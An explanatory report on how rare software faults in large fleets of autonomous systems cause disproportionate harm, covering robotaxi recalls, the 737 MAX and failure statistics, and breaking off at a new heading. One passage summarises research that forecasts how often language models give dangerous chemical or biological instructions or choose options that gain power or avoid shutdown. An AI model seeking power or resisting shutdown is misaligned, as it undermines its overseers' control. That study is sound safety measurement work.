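# Rare failures at scale: why bugs and hacks in widespread autonomous systems can cause disproportionate harm

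## The argument and where it comes from

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, slowed for a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, and then drove into the water. The regulator's account of the problem begins with this incident, but Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars in its driverless fleet because they all had the same defect.

The recall is an instance of a general problem with autonomous machines. When thousands of them run the same software, a failure that is very unlikely in any one machine can happen often across the group, or to many machines at once, and cause far more harm than its rarity suggests. The argument comes from robot ethics, the branch of applied philosophy concerned with the risks of robots and the duties of the people who build and use them. Its main sources are three texts from 2008, 2011 and 2016. Patrick Lin,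 a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, contributed to all three, and wrote the first two with the roboticist George Bekey and the philosopher Keith Abney. None of the texts sets out the whole argument, so a reader has to put it together from passages written for other purposes.

In this report, a *unit* is one deployed machine or one running copy of a program, such as a single robotaxi. A *fleet* is all the units that run the same software or depend on the same service. A *fault* is a defect in design, code, data or settings, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Waymo estimated in its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA (2026), that 100% of the cars had the flood defect. A *trigger* is the condition that activates a fault, in this case standing water on a road with a high speed limit. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that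 results. According to the regulator's letter to Waymo, NHTSA (2026), the software may let the car slow down and then drive into the water.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, counted in miles, hours or decisions. Waymo has a lot of exposure, with over half a million trips a week according to the company statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Only a small part of that use takes place on fast roads in heavy rain, which may be why the fault stayed hidden. The filing covers driving systems produced from March 2022 onwards, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) gives the flood of April 2026 as the first incident, so some cars may have carried the fault for four years. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports later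 recalls of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles for similar faults, after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### The three texts

The longest treatment is in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report on armed robots funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Lin, Bekey and Abney ask when the risk of deploying such machines is acceptable, and they distinguish how serious a harm would be from how likely it is. An asteroid ten kilometres across, for example, might end the human species but is very unlikely to arrive. They also ask how certain anyone can be of a probability estimate for a new kind of robot. Their questions about probability leave out how many robots there will be, even though they cite news accounts of more than 5,000 US robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. The number matters because, at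 the same chance of failure per mission, 5,000 robots can be expected to fail more often in total than one.

Lin and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of error. Teams of programmers write programs of millions of lines, no member of the team knows the whole program, and parts of it can interact in ways that nobody has tried. Testing cannot cover every case, because a battlefield is less orderly than a test site, designers cannot anticipate every contingency, and nobody can run a complex program through all its possible uses. Lin and colleagues point out that users still routinely find new errors in commercial software that was tested before release. Robots that learn make the problem harder because designers cannot predict what the robots will learn. If they could, they would simply program it in at the start.

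This leads to what the authors call the first-generation problem, which is that some faults show only once they have harmed somebody. They reach it by comparing three ways of deciding that a risk is unacceptable: leaving it to each individual's judgement, asking what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would think, or demanding objective evidence. They prefer objective evidence, but showing that a robot poses an unacceptable risk seems to require that some first generation has already suffered from it. With Internet software, they say, early mistakes are not too serious and a patch can repair them, whereas an armed robot's mistakes may kill people before anyone has written the patch. They propose long, staged testing away from people, until the robots make no more mistakes on average than human soldiers. They concede that such testing will still miss some faults and that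 a kill switch works only after something has gone wrong.

The size of the first generation matters a good deal, though the authors do not discuss this. If it is a single prototype, the first accident reveals the fault in time for everyone else to avoid it, but if several thousand identical units are already in service, all of them have the fault by then.

Three years later, *Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World* (2011), a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, extended the same authors' concerns to robots in general. Lin's notice about it, *Robot Ethics*, posted at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists its three broad categories as safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. The part on safety contrasts office software, where an error usually means some lost work, with machinery such as a car or a robot, where even a tiny flaw can kill. It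 then discusses hacking, which the authors expect to matter more as robots become networked and people depend on them more.

The argument's scope depends on what counts as a robot. In 2008 the authors defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where thinking means something more deliberative than a mechanical reaction. It cannot depend entirely on human control, which rules out a child's remote-controlled car, and it needs some mobility, even if only a swivelling turret. The definition in the 2011 paper still requires sensing, thinking and acting but not an electromechanical body, so it can include software robots. This wider definition suits the argument better, because programs are far easier to copy than vehicles and a trading program can do plenty of damage without a physical body.

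In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) comes closest to the idea of many machines failing together when he discusses insurance in a list of open questions. Some people expect very safe cars to put insurers out of business. Lin replies that the opposite could happen, because cars that are networked together and open to wireless hacking could have "mega-accidents". He compares these with the "flash crash" of May 2010, an episode involving trading programs in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Most of the paper concerns what a car should do when it cannot avoid a crash (he doubts, for example, that braking is always the safest default), and he points out that these dilemmas would remain even if the technology were perfect. He does not expect it to be perfect, since software errors still lead cash machines to pay out tens of thousands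 of dollars too much, even though banks have their own money at stake.

The comparison is useful but loose. According to the two US market regulators, whose findings Lin cites, many firms' trading programs reacted to one large automated sale and then to one another. These were not copies of a single program, so the flash crash is better evidence of how quickly problems can spread between connected machines than of the danger of a shared fault, although a fleet of networked cars could have both problems.

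### The argument in five premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Complex software keeps faults that nobody has yet discovered.
2. The units of a fleet share those faults, because they run the same software.
3. A large fleet builds up so much exposure that even rare triggers occur, and some triggers reach many units together.
4. Machines that act on the world turn software errors into injury, damage or loss.
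5. Correction takes time, so the failure can repeat or spread before anybody has removed the fault.

The conclusion is that a fault that very rarely appears in any one unit can still cause disproportionate harm, meaning far more than its rarity suggests, either in total or because the harm happens all at once.

The authors state outright, in both the 2008 report and the 2011 paper, that complex software keeps undiscovered faults and that machines that act turn errors into harm. They seem to take for granted that units share their faults. In 2008 they write that the next generation of a technology can correct its errors, which makes most sense if the whole present generation has those errors, rather than a few defective units.

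The premise about exposure is largely an addition to these sources. Lin's discussion of mega-accidents is relevant to its second half, and the 2008 report comes close to the premise in a passage on power cuts. Lin and colleagues write that in 2003 a single fallen tree triggered a series of computer-initiated blackouts that affected tens of millions of customers in the eastern United States and Canada, with almost no time for a human to intervene. This example again involves a failure spreading along a chain. The report does not develop the simpler idea that a rare failure becomes common merely because the systems are used so much.

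The sources supply about half of what the argument needs on correction. The first-generation problem implies that correction starts after the first harm, but not how long it takes or how much harm a fleet does in the meantime. Lin gives a worrying example: Microsoft had been trying since 2009 to retire Windows XP, but many users, some of them running critical military systems, still would not give it up. The Waymo recall suggests that at least part of a correction can be faster. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps on the day of the flood, though it was still working on the permanent remedy when the regulator wrote to it in May.

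Widespread use is enough to produce a large total number of accidents, even without shared software, since a thousand cars with a thousand different rare faults would also have accidents regularly. With shared software, the accidents may happen together and all have the same cause, but a single repair can also stop them all.

### Two accidents with single machines

The authors' two main examples are a drone and a cannon, and in each case one machine failed.

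The drone was an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy. On 2 August 2010, its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. Its program should then have brought it back to base, but it flew north-west instead. According to a Navy captain's statement in The Register (2010), it flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators recovered it through another ground station. The Navy attributed the episode to a "software anomaly", according to FlightGlobal (2010). The lost link was the trigger, the software flaw was the fault, and flying the wrong way was the failure. The Register also mentions an unfortunate action by a user, which suggests that the full trigger was more specific than a lost link.

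The authors' drone example illustrates a software fault well. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, evidently because it believed the others might have the fault too. But none of these accounts describes a second aircraft going astray, and six is a small fleet. According to Navy figures in FlightGlobal, the Fire Scouts had flown a little over 1,000 hours since December 2006, and a single failure in that time gives only a very rough idea of the rate.

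The cannon is a weaker example. In October 2007 a 35mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control at the South African army's training centre in Lohatla. The 2008 report for the Navy describes it as a semi-autonomous robotic cannon and gives nine soldiers killed and 14 wounded; Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, gives nine killed and 15 injured. The 2011 paper uses the accident to illustrate what a small software flaw can do. But by January 2008, eleven months before the date on that report, the army's board of inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police both ruled out a software glitch. He writes that technicians had just finished repairing the gun, and that when it next fired, the mount swung 90 degrees to the left and the gun fired eight shells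 in two seconds.

So the case should not be used as evidence about software. It is better evidence about fleets, though it was not originally cited for that purpose. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Semono quotes the South African defence minister complaining that the manufacturer had never reported it. Many units shared a weakness, and the early warning did not reach the people who needed it. Software still differs from the guns in that a fault in copied code is present in every copy from the start, whereas metal parts wear at different speeds.

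The 2008 report does mention one episode involving several machines. US forces in Iraq reportedly stopped using a number of armed TALON SWORDS ground robots in April 2008, after early accounts that the robots had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later accounts contradicted this and described only malfunctions during development and testing, so the episode is weak evidence too.

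Extending the argument from one machine to a fleet requires knowing how often a fault causes a failure per hour or mile of use, and whether the machines encounter its trigger separately or together. None of these cases provides all of that information.

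## How a rare failure becomes a regular event

### Rate and exposure

Engineers describe how often a fault causes a failure with a failure rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda), which is the average number of failures per mile, hour or decision. If the fleet's total exposure is E, then:

expected number of failures = λ × E

chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−λ × E)

The second formula comes from the chance that nothing goes wrong. A car gets through one mile without a failure with probability 1 − λ, and through E miles with probability (1 − λ)^E. For small λ this is almost exactly exp(−λ × E), so the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−λ × E). The formula assumes that λ is the same for every mile and that a failure in one mile doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*,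 make the same assumptions about autonomous cars. They accept that neither may strictly hold, but think the model is close enough for many practical purposes.

Suppose a fault causes one failure per 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 600,000 miles daily and can expect the failure about every 17 days. Waymo already operates a fleet of about this size. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company update that EVwire relayed in 2026, or about 150 miles a day for each of the 3,791 cars in its flood recall.

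| Exposure | Miles | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, one year | 12,000 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| One driver, 60 years | 720,000 | 0.072 | 6.9% |
| Fleet, one day | 600,000 | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| Fleet, one week | 4.2 million | 0.42 | 34% |
| Fleet, 30 days | 18 million | 1.8 | 83% |
| Fleet, one year | 219 million | 21.9 | nearly 100% |

A passenger on a ten-mile trip has a one-in-a-million chance of experiencing the failure, whether the company runs one car or 4,000. But with 4,000 cars, the company should expect about 22 failures a year, and as the fleet grows, the annual number becomes more predictable in percentage terms.

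The failure rate, λ, is an average over very different conditions. For a single fault, it is roughly the frequency of the trigger multiplied by the chance that the fault then causes a failure. If a car meets a trigger once in 100,000 miles and mishandles it one time in a hundred, the rate is again one failure per 10 million miles. λ can therefore change without any change to the software, for example when a fleet moves from a dry city to a rainy one and meets flooded roads more often. The rates of unrelated faults also add up, so ten faults that each cause one failure per 10 million miles together cause one per million miles.

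### Estimates for two real fleets

Companies and regulators occasionally publish this kind of estimate after an accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2023) reports that the Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled them about 20 feet forward as it tried to get out of traffic. The pedestrian suffered critical injuries. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 units, all with the defect, and software dating back to October 2021.

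Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations, partly because the circumstances were so rare. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 150 miles a day, as in the example above, the fleet would have one such collision every ten weeks to 23 months. With 4,000 cars, there would be one every 17 days to five and a half months. Cruise said publicly that the low estimated rate might have made a recall unnecessary, and for a single car the estimate is reassuring. However, the range is wide, and it is the company's own estimate, based on one known accident and a model of how similar ones might happen.

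The second estimate concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with human pilots. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to do this repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) December 2018 analysis of the risk to the rest of the fleet. The FAA calculated that without a repair to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, even though an emergency directive had already reminded pilots how to respond. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing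 to have a repair ready by July 2019.

Fifteen crashes in 30 years is one every two years. But if all 4,800 aircraft flew for the whole 30 years, that is one crash per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft, so an airline with a few dozen of them might never have had one. As with Cruise, the number is alarming only for the fleet as a whole.

The estimate was probably far too low. It assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The committee's staff doubt this, since one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. If the number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who fail, an assumption of one in ten would have given about 150 crashes. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, came on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the FAA prepared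 its analysis. The worldwide fleet, which had grown to 387 aircraft, had flown at most about 100 aircraft-years in that time. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that period was on the order of 1%. It seems more likely that the rate was wrong than that the FAA was very unlucky. A forecast that multiplies a failure rate by a fleet's exposure is only as good as the rate, and part of the rate is usually a guess.

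### Why testing misses these faults

Besides the gaps in testing that Lin and colleagues describe, testing has a statistical limit that would remain even if test conditions matched real ones perfectly. A company that tests its cars for a million miles has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how much testing is enough. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars fail less than once every 10 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one in 10 million, the chance of driving E miles without a failure would be exp(−E / 10 million). This falls to 5% when E is about 30 million, because exp(−3) is close to 0.05. So the company needs about 30 million failure-free miles, three times the 10 million miles in its claim, to make that claim with 95% confidence. If one failure occurs during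 the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million miles.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, "95% confidence" means that if the cars were worse than claimed, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the cars have a 95% chance of being safe enough.

A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about five and a half years to cover 30 million miles. A commercial fleet of 4,000 would need 50 days. The quickest way to collect the evidence is to deploy the cars, which is the first-generation problem again. Strictly speaking, the evidence also applies only to software that does not change. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies usually update their cars during road testing, and that a major update or a move to a new environment can change the failure rate.

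In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) quotes their answer as hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. The lower figure now looks achievable. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the cars drove much of that distance as a public taxi service, with passengers on board and several generations of software, so it is not the pre-deployment test that people had in mind in 2016.

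Zhao and colleagues propose reducing the miles needed by also counting evidence from outside the road test. An assessor might be fairly confident before the test that the cars are much safer than required, for example because engineers have verified a simple backup system that stops the car. Out of all the assumptions consistent with that partial belief, the method uses the one least favourable to the cars and updates it with the test results. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the true rate is a hundred times lower than one in 10 million. By their formula, about 16 million failure-free miles would then raise the assessor's confidence that the cars meet the target to 95%. That is about half the miles the rule of three requires, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because confidence here means the assessor's degree of belief. The reduction depends on the initial 80%, and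 it is hard to see where such confidence would come from for the learned parts of a driving system.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulated miles are cheap and hurt nobody, but measuring rare failures with random scenarios still takes a very large number of runs. Norden and colleagues show that this number grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Estimating a one-in-10-million probability to within about 10% would take roughly a billion random runs.

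Simulations can estimate how often a rare failure happens by approaching it in steps. Each simulated drive gets a score for how close it came to a crash, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The program discards the safest drives in a batch, replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones, and repeats this until the drives reach the level of danger that counts as a failure. It then estimates the probability of failure by multiplying together the fractions of drives kept at each stage. Six stages that each keep one drive in ten give a probability of one in a million, even though no single stage depends on an event rarer than one in ten. Norden and colleagues applied the method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that needs human supervision, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

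Commercial systems fail less often, which makes the search harder. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck with engineers from Torc Robotics. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck while sensor errors made that vehicle appear slightly out of place. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, that shows only that the truck would crash in fewer than about one in 670 such manoeuvres.

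Warner and colleagues then tried two targeted methods. In adaptive stress testing, a second program learns by trial and error which sensor errors cause a crash, and is rewarded for choosing likely errors over far-fetched ones. After training, 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision, but the failures were mostly variations on one pattern. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far to propose new ones. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs, and these were more varied and more plausible. The researchers judged that the truck could not have avoided four of the nine, which left five mistakes by the planning software. Each method also needed 1,000 training runs first, so the gain over random testing is smaller than the 300 runs suggest, but still large because random testing found nothing.

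These results show that failures exist and help engineers repair them. They do not give a failure rate per mile, because the search deliberately looks for failures and nobody knows exactly how often real sensors make such errors. The tester also has to choose the scenario, so a search through cut-in manoeuvres will not show what the truck does on a flooded road. Cruise's fault would have appeared only in a simulation that included a pedestrian lying in front of the car.

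### Forecasting from a small sample

For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, exposure is the number of queries users send. Developers test these models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-10-million failure would happen about 100 times daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none has occurred. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested that company's models.

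The method relies on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. An ordinary test records one answer and marks it good or bad. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability that a query will produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 passes most ordinary tests, but its elicitation probability is 0.001, which is useful information. If the queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

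1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, this is close to 1 − exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), which is the earlier formula with the sum of the individual probabilities in place of λ × E. The failure rate now varies from query to query, often enormously, and a few unusually risky queries may contribute most of the danger. A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include the riskiest one in 100,000.

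To estimate how risky that query would be, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the values near the top. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

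In their main experiment, they generated queries meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

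The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from up to 500,000 queries. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer, just as a fleet of cars can have regular failures even if no single car is dangerous. Another experiment used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business might write to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. It tested whether any of them would lead the model to choose an undesirable option in a multiple-choice test, such as one that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any one set of instructions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

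This is probably the most direct attempt to deal with the gap between testing and deployment, but the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and real ones may be millions of times larger. The authors expect the line to continue but have not shown that it does. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecast also depends on only ten scores, so an unrepresentative test can make it inaccurate.

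The method could be hard to transfer to physical machines. It needs a measure of how close each case came to failure, and a fault with a sharp trigger may produce no near misses. For example, a program that fails on a particular date may work perfectly until then.

### More miles also mean more benefit

One objection to counting failures across a fleet is that the count ignores how much the fleet is used. Four thousand cars have more accidents than one, but they also carry more passengers, and the rate per mile is unchanged. If human drivers would have caused more harm over the same distance, the larger fleet is an improvement despite having more accidents.

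The evidence on robotaxis supports this objection fairly well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compared eleven types of crash with estimates for human drivers. According to a summary by the website Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

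In a newer study from outside the company, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They removed duplicate and trivial reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but its rate was 4% higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small.

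The study has important limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not use freeways during the period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes were serious enough to count. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage, so the result does not show whether driverless cars in general are safer. Even so, the overall difference is large, and two comparisons using different methods found a difference in the same direction.

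Even in a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall, a single rare fault can cancel a noticeable part of the safety benefit. In the update that EVwire relayed, Waymo claims that its cars had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over some 220 million miles, or about one fewer per 5 million miles. A fault like Cruise's would cancel about half of that gain if it caused a serious injury every 10 million miles, and about a twentieth if it caused one every 100 million. These figures combine two companies' estimates, so they give only a sense of scale.

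Crash statistics also include only failures that have already happened. If a fault had caused no failure in the 56.7 million miles of the 2025 study, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one in 19 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars drives that distance in a month, so the fault could still cause a failure as often as once a month. One more ordinary collision a month would hardly matter, because it would barely change the average. A failure that could kill many people would matter more, because the safety record might look excellent until the first one happened.

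So the objection succeeds against the simplest version of the argument. If benefits grow as fast as the number of failures, and each failure does the same amount of harm, a large number of failures is no reason to prefer a small fleet. It would be a reason if harm grew faster than use, for example because many failures happened together and overwhelmed responders.

High volume alone gives no reason to expect many failures at once. In the example of 4,000 cars, the average is 0.06 failures a day. If the failures are independent, two or more will fall on the same day about once in 19 months, and five or more about once in 450,000 years. If five cars did fail on one afternoon, chance would be a very poor explanation, and it would make more sense to look for a common cause.

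## When many units fail for the same reason

Several units can fail on the same day in three ways. In an *independent coincidence*, each unit fails for its own reasons and the shared timing is chance. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault, trigger or outside service affects them all. In *contagion*, one unit's failure causes another's through contact or communication, as when trading programs reacted to one another's sales in the flash crash. Coincidence almost never produces a large cluster of failures, as the example of 4,000 cars showed, so a large cluster almost certainly has a common cause or has spread from unit to unit.

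### A shared fault needs a shared trigger

Every car in Waymo's flood recall had the same defect, but the recall began with one car in one flood, presumably because few of the others met deep water on a fast road that day. Units that share a fault can all fail in the same way, but they fail at the same time only if they meet the trigger at the same time. Some triggers are scattered, such as a pedestrian lying in front of a car. Others reach many units within the same hour, such as a storm over a city, a calendar date, a faulty update or the loss of a service that every car depends on.

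The Boeing 787, a long-haul airliner, had a software fault that could disable all four of its main generator control units at once. Each unit, which helped manage the aircraft's electrical generators, contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If a crew had switched on all four units at the same time, they would all have entered failsafe mode together, according to the FAA's safety directive in the Federal Register (2015). The aircraft would have lost all its alternating-current power, whatever it was doing, and the pilots could have lost control. The directive does not explain why the limit was 248 days, but a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second takes about 248 and a half days to reach 2³¹, a common limit for stored whole numbers.

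An airliner has several generators so that it can keep flying if one fails. This protects it against wear, because parts wear out at different times, but not against counters that all started at the same moment. If the crew had started the four units a day apart, the same fault would have shut them down a day apart. Units on different aircraft were less likely to fail together, since airlines do not power up all their 787s at the same moment. So although every unit had the same fault, failures were almost perfectly correlated within an aircraft and probably almost uncorrelated between aircraft.

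Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and the directive doesn't mention it occurring on any flight. The FAA still thought it urgent enough to skip the usual public comment period. It told the operators of the 28 affected US aircraft to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it expected to take an hour and cost $85 each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required corrected software on the 55 US aircraft affected by then.

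### How correlation changes the worst days

Suppose a fleet has N units and each has a chance p of failing on a given day. The fleet can expect Np failures a day, whether or not the failures are connected. Correlation changes how far the daily number strays from that average. Statisticians measure this spread with the variance:

variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two units. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula adds p(1 − p) for each unit, which is the variance of a single event that either happens or does not, and ρp(1 − p) for each ordered pair of different units. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, far more than the number of units in a large fleet. Even a small correlation can therefore account for most of the variance. The square root of the variance is the standard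 deviation, which measures the spread in failures per day.

For a fleet of 10,000 units, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any day, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No more than two failures on 92% of days |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | About 100 units fail together on one day in 100 |
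| 1 | 1 | 100 | All 10,000 fail together on one day in 10,000 |

When failures are rare, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance that a second unit fails on a day when the first one does. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises that chance to about 1%, a hundred times the usual one in 10,000. A trigger that occurs on one day in 100 and makes 1% of the fleet fail is enough to produce this correlation.

The standard deviation does not determine how bad the worst day is. Suppose the units nearly always fail independently, but on one day in a million all 10,000 fail together. This also gives a correlation of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 10. A city's hospitals might cope with 100 crashes in a day but could not cope with 10,000. Anyone planning for the worst day therefore needs to know what the trigger is and how many units it can reach.

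Correlation can also hide a fault for years. If failures are independent, this fleet has at least one on 63% of days, and its operator soon learns that something is wrong. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the operator has a 69% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. Applying the rule of three to those 36.5 million failure-free days of use, with each unit counted separately, would then put the failure rate below one in 12 million, when the true rate is one in 10,000. The rule assumes that each day of use is a separate test, but here 10,000 units running on the same day count as one test.

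### Driving into a wildfire

Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018), in *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*, imagine a strongly correlated failure on the road. A wildfire approaches a Los Angeles freeway full of self-driving cars, and the police close the freeway. The routing software reroutes the cars along a two-lane ridge road, because its map does not yet show that the neighbourhoods there are on fire. Nobody has trained the cars to recognise flames, so their sensors register the road as clear. Thousands of cars drive into the fire and off the road, three or four every second, until the wrecks block the way and the software looks for another route. Engineers then take weeks to work out what happened and patch millions of identical cars.

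This is a story, and some of its details are hard to believe. Three or four cars a second is 11,000 to 14,000 an hour, enough to fill five or six ordinary freeway lanes. The chain of causes is believable, though, and resembles Waymo's flood, where the cars' software also mishandled a hazard on the road. In the story, a routing program sends all the cars to the hazard, which shows how shared routing can expose a whole fleet to a local trigger. Human drivers escaping a closed freeway might have scattered, and a fire on one ridge would have caught only some of them.

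The loss of the cars is mainly a common-cause failure, since each car would have taken the same road if it had been alone. Feldman and his co-authors compare the cars to stampeding buffalo, which suggests contagion instead. Better communication might even have saved most of the cars, since the burning ones vanish from the network one after another and nothing reacts. At three or four cars a second, about 200 more are lost with each minute of delay. In a second version of the story, a badly made car of another model breaks down and blocks the road early, which saves hundreds of lives. Feldman and his co-authors use this version to argue for mixed fleets.

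### Human drivers make mistakes together too

Human drivers' crashes can share causes too. Fog and ice affect thousands of drivers in the same hour, and holidays bring crowded roads and more drinking. A fair comparison with a robotaxi fleet's correlated failures therefore can't assume that human drivers crash independently.

But shared conditions can produce a surprisingly small correlation. Suppose 10,000 human drivers have one accident a day between them on average, 5% of days are icy, and ice makes every driver ten times as likely to crash. The drivers will average about seven accidents on an icy day and 0.7 on any other day. The correlation between any two drivers' accidents is then about 0.0002, and the daily total has a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 1 if accidents were independent. The correlation is low because more than 99.9% of drivers avoid an accident even on an icy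 day.

These numbers are only an illustration, and sudden fog on a busy motorway can have a much worse effect. Still, human drivers differ in skill and caution, and some stay at home in bad weather. Identical cars may nearly all mishandle the same condition, so the number of failures would depend mainly on how many cars meet it. The triggers for human accidents are also familiar. Police and hospitals can add staff on New Year's Eve, but they can't plan for a software fault that hasn't been discovered. Driverless cars do remove drunk driving, a well-known shared cause of human accidents. Human accidents do cluster, but the objection does not show that they can cluster as tightly as the failures of identical machines.

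### Whether different programs fail independently

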